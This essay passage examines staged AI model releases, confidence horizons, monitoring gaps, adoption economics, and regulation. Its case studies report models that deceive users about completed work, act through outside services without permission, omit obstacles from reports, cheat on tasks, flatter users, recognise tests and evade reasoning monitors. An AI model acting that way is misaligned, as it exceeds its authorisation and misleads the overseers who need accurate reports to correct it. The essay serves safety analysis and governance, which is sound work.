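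Withholding weights has drawbacks too. In 2025, OpenAI announced its first open language model in more than five years. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that businesses wanted to adapt models to specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A hosted model serves some of those needs badly. Withholding weights may also only delay the spread of an ability. In August, OpenAI expected that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had used against Hugging Face.

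### Objections to selective access

Partners don't behave like attackers, so a partner stage without misuse is weak evidence that a model is hard to misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would seriously try to misuse a model. A random group of 10,000 users would have a 37% chance of containing no such person. A group of 10,000 employees at vetted security companies would probably contain none, because the developer chose the companies to exclude such people. Months without misuse would then be almost as likely with a model that is easy to misuse as with one that isn't, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The developer can pay some early users to attack the model and treat the others' experience as evidence about usefulness and accidents only.

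A company with early access to a strong model also gains an advantage, because it can fix its products before its rivals can or look for weaknesses in theirs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen software before attackers have the same abilities. This is a good reason to favour defenders, but not large or well-connected ones in particular. The maintainers of free software that many companies rely on may need the help more. Governments can also narrow the group for their own reasons, as when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, or when Mythos 5 returned in July only for certain US organisations.

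*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose the early users. This would probably bring in a wider range of uses, and outside auditors could publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would end their access. A board would take time to set up and would need to see confidential evidence about the model. Until one exists, developers could publish their criteria for choosing partners and a date by which they will either widen access or explain why not.

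Wider stages of a release test the model on the public. People who join a drug trial agree to take part, but most people who used GPT-4o in April 2025 did not know they were testing its new manner. Every model must have first users, but releasing it to everyone at once includes everyone in the test. Starting with a small group exposes fewer people before a fault is found, though how large each step can be depends on the possible harm. Developers can also tell early users that the model is new and let them keep the old one. None of this helps outsiders such as Hugging Face, who cannot opt out, so developers need stronger evidence of safety before even a small release of a model that can act on other people's systems.

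Each stage can also make the next decision harder to reverse, because customers build products on a model and users become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A company can withdraw models quickly, as Anthropic did with its strongest ones in June 2026, but Anthropic was under a government order and had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

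A developer can reduce this pressure by agreeing on the terms for ending access before access begins. The example developer could give its partners access for three months, keep its previous model running so that they can switch back, and let the agreements lapse unless it decides to renew them. Someone would then have to justify continuing access rather than ending it.

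## Deciding when to widen access and when to withdraw it

The example developer's partners will lose access after three months unless the developer renews it. Suppose they have had one million conversations with the model by then and nobody has found a harmful answer. The developer can renew access for the same group, admit more people or end the trial. The clean record justifies some further use, and the developer needs to work out how much.

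### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out an answer for self-driving cars. They start from P, the probability, judged before any use, that the system never fails in the way that matters. If it is flawed, meaning that it can fail, nobody knows how often it would. Call x the chance that a flawed system would have got through its past use without failing, and k the future use divided by the past use. A flawed system then has a chance of x^(k+1) of getting through both. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no failure in the future use, given a clean past, is

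(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest probability of no failure in future use, as in conservative Bayesian inference. The worst case lies between the extremes, because a system that fails often (x near 0) would probably have failed already, and one that hardly ever fails (x near 1) would probably survive the future use too. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the worst case is x = 0.69, which gives a 0.94 probability of no failure.

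For the pilot of one million conversations, x = 0.69 means a harm rate of about one in 2.7 million. A model with that rate had a 69% chance of completing the pilot without harm, but has only a 16% chance of completing the next five million conversations without harm. A clean pilot lowers the probability that the model is flawed in this way from 10% to about 7%. Such a model has an 84% chance of causing harm in the next five million conversations, so the overall risk is 6%. Without a pilot, the worst-case risk would have been 10%.

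Bishop and colleagues call the amount of further use that a clean record supports, at a chosen level of confidence, the confidence horizon.

### How large each step can be

The table shows the P that a developer needs for different steps, as Bishop and colleagues calculated it.

| Future use ÷ past clean use (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
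| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

To be 95% confident of another million clean conversations, which would double total use, the developer needs a P of 0.82, because the pilot supplies the other 13 percentage points. For a hundredfold increase in total use, it needs a P of 0.947 (rounded to 0.95 in the table). It would need 0.95 with no pilot, so the pilot adds almost nothing. A developer that goes straight from a small trial to the general public is relying on what it believed before the trial.

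The developer makes better use of the record by widening access in smaller steps. If P is 0.9, the developer can be 95% confident that the next three million conversations will be clean. The partners would take nine months to have that many conversations, but the general public, at 100 million a week, would take five hours. Staff could hardly notice a problem in that time, let alone withdraw the model.

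Suppose the developer wants each horizon to last at least a week. It can then allow three million conversations in the first week. If that week passes without failures, the record grows to four million conversations, enough to allow 12 million in the second week. If there are still no failures, the developer can allow 48 million in the third week and 192 million in the fourth, which is more than the public would use. This takes only three weeks longer than an immediate release, provided that failures come to light at once. Each step carries a risk of failure of up to 5%, but the risk across all the steps is at most 10%, because the developer began 90% confident that the model would never fail.

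That belief is implausible for everyday faults, since every chat model makes some. It is more reasonable for a specific severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, if the model lacks the knowledge to do so. Bishop and colleagues also let an assessor replace "never fails" with "fails too rarely to matter over the period in question", but this approximation holds only for a limited time. If the developer is 90% confident that the harm rate is below one in ten billion, a rate just under that limit adds a risk of only 0.03% over three million conversations. Over a year of full public use, it adds about 41%. The developer would need new evidence from elsewhere, such as better tests, before the approximation stopped holding.

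### When use keeps growing

A horizon measured in conversations covers fewer days as more people join. If use stays constant, one clean year with k = 5 supports five more years. If use grows by the same amount each month, total use rises with the square of the time since launch. Total use may reach k + 1 times its present level, so the time since launch may reach √(k + 1) times its present length. For k = 5, one clean year then supports about another year and a half.

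New AI products often grow exponentially at first. If use doubles every D days, then total use to date, once the product has been out for a while, also doubles every D days. The horizon h is the time total use takes to reach k + 1 times its present level:

2^(h/D) = k + 1, so h = D × log₂(k + 1)

For k = 5, the horizon is about 2.6 doubling times, however long the clean record is. If use doubles every month, the horizon is about 2.6 months after one clean year and the same after two. The developer can lengthen it only by slowing the growth in use.

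A sudden expansion shortens the horizon even more. Bishop and colleagues describe a trial of five specialised vehicles that run for two years without an accident. With k = 5, the record would support ten more years for the same five vehicles. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months, but if it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

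### What staging can prevent

Releasing a model in stages reduces how many people its first failures reach and gives the developer a chance to stop. It does not make a flawed model any safer. If the developer eventually gives the model to everyone, the flaw will appear sooner or later, whether or not the release was staged.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, and staff take three days to notice the problem and withdraw the model. In that time, it would give about 430 harmful answers at 100 million conversations a week, or about 13 at three million a week.

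Rarer harms are likely to go undetected in the early stages of a release. A harm that happens once in 100 million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a pilot of one million, and at full scale would happen about once a week. If each instance is minor, the developer can still fix the fault afterwards. If a single instance could start an epidemic, a fix after the first failure would come too late, however gradually the developer had widened access.

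For such harms, a staged release is useful only if warning signs come first. Bishop and colleagues note that an assessor can count a near miss as a failure, for example when a car leaves its permitted limits without hitting anything. An AI developer could count every dangerous answer that a filter blocked, or every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a record with no near misses is stronger evidence of safety than a record with no disasters. But some disasters happen without near misses, and for those the developer has to rely on tests run before release.

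### Assumptions that AI breaks

Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. They think this is realistic for a vehicle in a mine, but they would apply the method to cars on public roads only over the short periods between upgrades.

Chat models change often too. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. After each update, the developer has to build a new track record unless it can show that the new version is no worse. Each part of the April 2025 update looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the parts together may have made the model sycophantic. Separate tests of each change are therefore weak evidence that the combined update is no worse.

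Even a mild change can remove most of the record's value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has a clean record from winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because bad conditions are rarer. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter evidence eventually makes no difference. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work. Those are probably harder to assess, because weather statistics show how summer differs from winter, whereas nobody can list everything that retraining has changed in a language model. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the model unchanged during each stage.

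Attackers are a more serious difficulty because they study the system and adapt to it. If one user in 10,000 tries to misuse the model, and each user holds one conversation, a million conversations contain about 100 attempts. By the rule of three, a clean record on 100 attempts leaves a success rate of up to 3% plausible. The developer should therefore calculate a separate horizon for misuse, counting only attempts. Even that horizon lapses when somebody publishes a new technique, because the record includes no attempts that used it.

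The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Bishop and colleagues point out that one test car cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. Similarly, a million conversations with vetted partners cannot sample all the ways the public will use a system. A random sample of the intended public is a much better basis for predicting ordinary use.

### What monitoring misses

A record is clean if nobody has seen a failure, and nobody sees them all. If monitoring detects a fraction d of failures, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p × d)^n, where p is the harm rate. The upper bound at 95% confidence becomes

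p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With perfect monitoring, one million conversations with no detected harm put an upper bound of three in a million on the harm rate. If the monitor catches only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 30 in a million, or up to 3,000 harmful conversations a week at full public use.

Poor monitoring also shortens the confidence horizon, because past use counts only to the extent that someone would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches a fraction d of failures, the effective value of k is k/d. A developer that wants to double total use (k = 1) with a monitor that catches a fifth of failures should read the table at k = 5, which requires a P of 0.92 instead of 0.82.

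The developer can estimate d by planting known failures among real conversations. If the monitor catches 60 of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 51%. Real failures may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so even 51% may be too high.

If nobody looks for a harm, d may be close to zero, and a record of any length is then almost useless as evidence. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

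Some harms also take time to appear, so the developer has to discount recent use. Suppose a harm becomes visible three months after the conversation that caused it, and use is doubling every month. Only an eighth of all conversations are more than three months old, so a million conversations with no reported harm count as only 125,000. The confidence horizon has to start from the last date whose results are known, which is three months ago. With k = 5 it extends 2.6 months from then, so it ended nearly two weeks ago. Use has already grown beyond what the evidence supports, even though every report so far has been good.

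### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty about harm is a reason to adopt AI slowly or quickly, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In the paper's example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%.

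Full adoption in this example takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because a disaster does more damage as the technology grows more powerful, and because a short delay matters less to the total benefit when growth is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage.

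These results depend on the assumption that society learns equally fast no matter how little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that society might learn more from early use. If so, society learns less by waiting than their model implies.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces their assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 5 in each period, and the two periods count equally. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only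 if the probability of harm is below 20%. If people can reverse adoption after discovering harm, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 33%, because they can avoid the damage in the second period. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives 50% because of a sign error, but his own payoffs give 33%.) If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 20%, the best choice with these payoffs is to adopt at half scale.

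Reversibility therefore matters as much as the probability of harm in Gans's model. His case for speed fits hosted models fairly well, but for downloadable weights his model supports caution, for a reason similar to Acemoglu and Lensman's.

His assumption about learning also favours large releases too much when the harm is fairly common. If a model does harm once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot with 1% of the public's weekly use is almost certain to produce an example. The other 99% would increase exposure to the harm but add hardly any information about whether it exists. If the harm happens once in 100 million conversations, the pilot has a 1% chance of producing an example and full use has a 63% chance, so detecting rarer harms like this does require wide use. That is a good reason for a wide release only if the harm is mild enough to accept.

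Supporters of a pause also have to explain what anyone will learn from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, makes this point about the pause that prominent AI researchers called for in 2023. Supporters of early use have to explain what it will teach, too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, argues that not every early deployment produces learning automatically. A pilot is worth more if its tests and measurements will still be useful when the company switches to another AI model.

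In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They point out that a side effect may become visible only with time, however widely people use the technology. In their model, a company gains more from success than society does, or bears less of the harm, and it may know things the regulator does not. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator does not penalize a company for staying below the cap, since the company may be waiting for news it has reason to expect.

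A developer could set itself such a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave its level open, but the confidence horizon offers one way to choose it. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back once it has spread. The developer of a hosted model can scale it back, and could therefore reasonably move faster than they recommend.

The developer's next step should depend on which kind of harm it is worried about. For harms that appear slowly, it can keep the number of users steady and wait. For harms that are rare but mild, it has to admit more users to find them.

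### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how a developer can misread the evidence from a small trial. OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, even though its testers were uneasy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the update, known internally as HH, was one of several candidates. Trial users were also more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter.

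The users' approval was weak evidence that HH was sound, because people tend to like flattery. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose users would prefer 90% of sycophantic versions to the existing model, and 70% of sound ones. Their approval would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.3, slightly raising the odds that the version is sycophantic. If the tone team would object to 60% of sycophantic versions and 10% of sound ones, its objection would have a ratio of 6. Someone who began with a 10% probability that HH was sycophantic, and treated the two signals as independent, should have raised it to about 46%. Approval could be strong evidence that HH was sound only if users liked sycophantic versions much less than sound ones.

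When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Withdrawing HH therefore reduced the sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

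The more serious harm took months to become clear. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and it is hard to know how much ChatGPT contributed to any one of them. But a company that judged the episode by how quickly it withdrew HH would have missed the larger problem.

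OpenAI later found that 0.07% of users in a sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people across all its users. On its own, this figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress, since some people in any large population have these conditions. Comparing users of two versions would be more informative. If the old version had a rate of 0.07% and the new one doubled it, a trial with about 34,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI already ran trials that compared versions, but to detect such an effect it would have needed to measure distress as well as approval and run the trials long enough for distress to develop.

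After the episode, OpenAI planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. This feedback could reveal complaints that approval ratings don't capture.

### Writing the rules in advance

Staff who are deciding whether to withdraw a popular model will be under pressure to keep it. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer can protect its later decisions from such pressure by writing the rules before the release. The example developer might adopt these:

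| Action | Condition | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen access | No severe harm found; enough time for slow harms to appear; monitors catch at least half of planted failures; the next stage fits within the confidence horizon | A senior manager, with the safety team's written agreement |
| Pause widening | 16 or more everyday faults in a million conversations, an unexplained objection from expert testers, or a failed monitor | Any member of the safety team |
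| Withdraw the model | 25 or more everyday faults in a million conversations, or one confirmed severe harm | The safety officer on duty, without further approval |
| Restore it | Staff have found the cause, and the replacement passes a new test for it | A senior manager, who publishes the reason |

The thresholds for everyday faults, such as false claims about finished work, come from a decision to accept faults in one in 100,000 conversations. A model at that rate would produce an average of ten faults per million conversations, and would reach the pause threshold of 16 by chance about 5% of the time. A model with twice the accepted rate would reach it about 84% of the time. If the developer checks every million conversations, a model at the accepted rate has a more than 90% chance of being paused unnecessarily at least once in 52 checks. That is tolerable if a pause only delays new users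 for a few days. An unnecessary withdrawal would do more harm, so the withdrawal threshold is higher, and a model at the accepted rate would reach it less than once in 20,000 checks. Both thresholds assume that the monitor detects every fault, so the developer has to lower them if it misses some.

The expected-loss rule justifies a short pause even when the probability of danger is small, so a tester's unexplained unease should be enough reason to stop an expansion. It might not be enough to justify withdrawing a model that people already rely on.

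One severe harm is enough reason to withdraw the model, because the confidence horizon depends on the probability that the model never fails. After a failure that probability is zero, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method then gives no support for further use.

The rules should also say how much notice users will get and which version will replace a withdrawn model, and staff should test that version for the same fault. OpenAI undid the April update quickly, but retiring GPT-4o took much longer. OpenAI (2026) says it brought the model back in August 2025 after some paying users said they needed more time to move important work to another model. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Months of notice are reasonable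 when a model is merely old, but a model that is doing harm should be withdrawn at once, with its predecessor ready to take over.

The example developer still needs a likelihood ratio of 0.09 or lower for a public release. Suppose it considers a harm rate of one in 100,000 conversations unsafe and half that rate safe, and its monitor catches half of all failures. One million conversations with no detected failures then give a ratio of 0.082, just below the limit. These conversations need to come from a random sample of the public, because the partners don't use the model as the public will. The standard the developer wrote at the start has no rule for such a sample. The developer would have to add one, with its own loss ratio, and publish the reason before seeing any results.

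## Holding a model back, and what regulators can require

A release standard matters most when it stops a launch that a company was counting on. OpenAI voluntarily cancelled a finished model in September 2026, and Anthropic voluntarily paused its releases two months later.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI confirmed a day before its annual developer conference that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's researchers raised the safety concerns during internal testing. They found "higher levels of deception" about what the model had and hadn't done, and saw it act through outside services without asking permission.

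Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). She said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. An agent that can't open a file can give up or look for another way in, so training it to give up less often may also teach it to exceed its authorisation. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

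OpenAI's statements to the press gave no failure rates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads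 similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

Outside testing led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group, which studies biological risks, received access on 26 October. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. The evidence that the fix worked would be stronger if the new version also refused requests that OpenAI had not seen.

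The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the security company Gray Swan, gives a more favourable comparison. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios amount to far fewer independent tests than the total number of runs, and a model that recognises tests more often may behave better in them than in real use.

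OpenAI's decisions fit a rule of releasing a model if it behaves at least as well as the one it replaces. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, which did worse than GPT-6, and released GPT-6.2, which did about as well as GPT-6. OpenAI has not stated such a rule, and three decisions can't establish one. If it does work this way, each model's safety depends on whether the first in the series was safe enough. It is doubtful that GPT-6 Astra was, because the UK's AISI had found that it attacked outsiders in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

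Cancelling GPT-6.1 also did fairly little harm. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra and waited only a few weeks longer than planned for something better. When a delay does little harm, the loss ratio is high, and a modest doubt is enough to justify holding a model back. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that had no substitute.

### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed two separate delays, which some news reports treated as one. In one, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this passage, along with Amodei's statement that the company had limited its own staff's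 use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

The other delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which Anthropic postponed from November to January for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

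Some of the measures take up staff or time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

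Critics doubt that the delays are long enough to matter. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei’s essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

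Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, because he is describing how the delay affects Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, while they are estimating how it affects when dangerous AI arrives. That timing also depends on other companies and on the smaller-scale research that Anthropic is continuing.

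The conditions for resuming are harder to defend. Amodei did not say what share of attacks the classifiers may miss, or what would count as satisfactory progress by January. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the protections improved enough or the company was just unwilling to wait longer. Anthropic could publish its targets now without helping attackers much, since a target such as "fewer than 1% of attacks by our testers succeed" would not reveal how to carry out an attack.

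### Competition and revenue

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that caution is profitable. Nolan also describes rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these rumours may have affected the price.

Competition can weaken a company's reasons for waiting even if its managers care about public safety. Suppose a developer with a loss ratio of 100 withholds a model, and 90% of its would-be users switch to a rival's equally risky one. Withholding then prevents only a tenth of the harm. The users who switch still get most of the benefits, so society also loses only about a tenth as much from the delay, and society's ratio stays near 100. But the developer loses all the revenue. If it counts that revenue as the cost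 of delay, its own ratio falls to 10, and it would release the model at a probability of danger of up to 9% instead of 1%.

Companies could avoid losing customers to each other by waiting together, but agreements between competitors carry legal risks. Ha's report mentions a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development. A legal requirement on every developer would prevent the loss of customers without a private agreement. This is one of the better arguments for regulation, and it holds even if every company is well-intentioned.

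### What the regulator sees

A regulator usually works from evidence that the developer chose to collect and submit. Suppose an unsafe model would pass a certain test 10% of the time and a safe one 90%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.11, which is fairly strong evidence of safety. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and submits only the best result, an unsafe model has a 65% chance of passing at least one, and a safe model is almost certain to. The ratio rises to about 0.65, but the regulator can't tell from the submission that the other tests were run.

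Drug regulators have dealt with this by learning about trials before the results are known. Erick Turner and colleagues showed how much this matters in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), which compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. An AI regulator that received only finished safety reports would be in the same position as the journals' readers.

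Regulators' incentives also distort their decisions. Officials take the blame for approving a product that kills people, but hardly anyone notices a needless delay, so regulators lean towards delay. Developers lean towards release, and the two biases may partly offset each other, but they may not be the same size.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated the size of the regulator's error in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The conventional standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They calculated what that figure should be for different diseases by weighing the harm from each kind of error. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the figure was between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The conventional standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer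 and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. A regulator that set one standard for all AI models would have the same problem, since the loss ratio varies with what a model can do and who can use it.

### Lessons from drugs, aircraft and reactors

Drug companies test a new drug in stages, usually starting with fewer than 100 people, then several hundred, then up to about 3,000 before approval. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators therefore expect to discover rarer reactions after the drug goes on sale.

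Drug regulators often discover side effects late. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, found that reporting systems typically missed about 94% of reactions. If a system catches only 6% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 17 times as high as it would be if the same number of reports came from a system that caught them all. Reports are especially weak evidence when a drug causes a condition that is already common. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale in the United States from 1999 to 2004, when its maker withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. Doctors could not tell which of their patients' heart attacks it had caused, but a controlled trial showed that the drug raised the risk. OpenAI has the same difficulty telling whether ChatGPT caused a user's distress, which is a reason to require comparison groups as well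 as incident reports.

The approach transfers imperfectly to AI because developers revise their models every few months, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

Aviation regulators accept that nobody can test software for a billion hours, so they look at how a company developed it. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets stricter requirements the worse a failure would be. Software whose failure could destroy an aircraft has to meet 71 objectives, and 30 of them must be checked by someone other than the person who did the work. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that exercises it.

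This works only if the company has judged the danger correctly at the start. Boeing did not class a failure of the flight-control software on its 737 MAX as potentially catastrophic, and it let the software act on data from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing prepared a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

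Requirements tracing also works poorly for language models, because nobody can say which of a model's parameters implement "do not deceive the user". An AI regulator could still inspect parts of the development process, such as how the developer screened its training data, whether it trained the model on its own tests, and who could overrule the safety team.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two kinds of evidence about software that protects a reactor. The operator has to show "production excellence", meaning that the makers followed good practice and tested the software thoroughly. Independent assessors also have to examine the finished software and the test programme. Neither kind of evidence can make up for failings in the other.

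Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed such arguments in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). In one plausible example, adding a second kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found cases where a second set of entirely favourable evidence lowered confidence, so a regulator can't assume that more evidence always helps.

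The nuclear approach suits the example developer's main difficulty. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of recognising a test and behaving well, adding similar prompts cannot lower the likelihood ratio below 0.3. Suppose assessors also inspect the training process, and would pass all safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. If the two checks fail independently, their combined ratio is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is the ratio the developer needs for a public release. If both checks rely on the model's written reasoning, they may fail together, which would make the combined ratio higher.

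### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to assess and disclose risks, without requiring a regulator's approval before release.

| Law | Evidence before release | Disclosure | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers must evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks | A safety report to the EU's AI Office | Incident reports, fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
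| California's SB 53 | No set level of safety, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks | The framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations |

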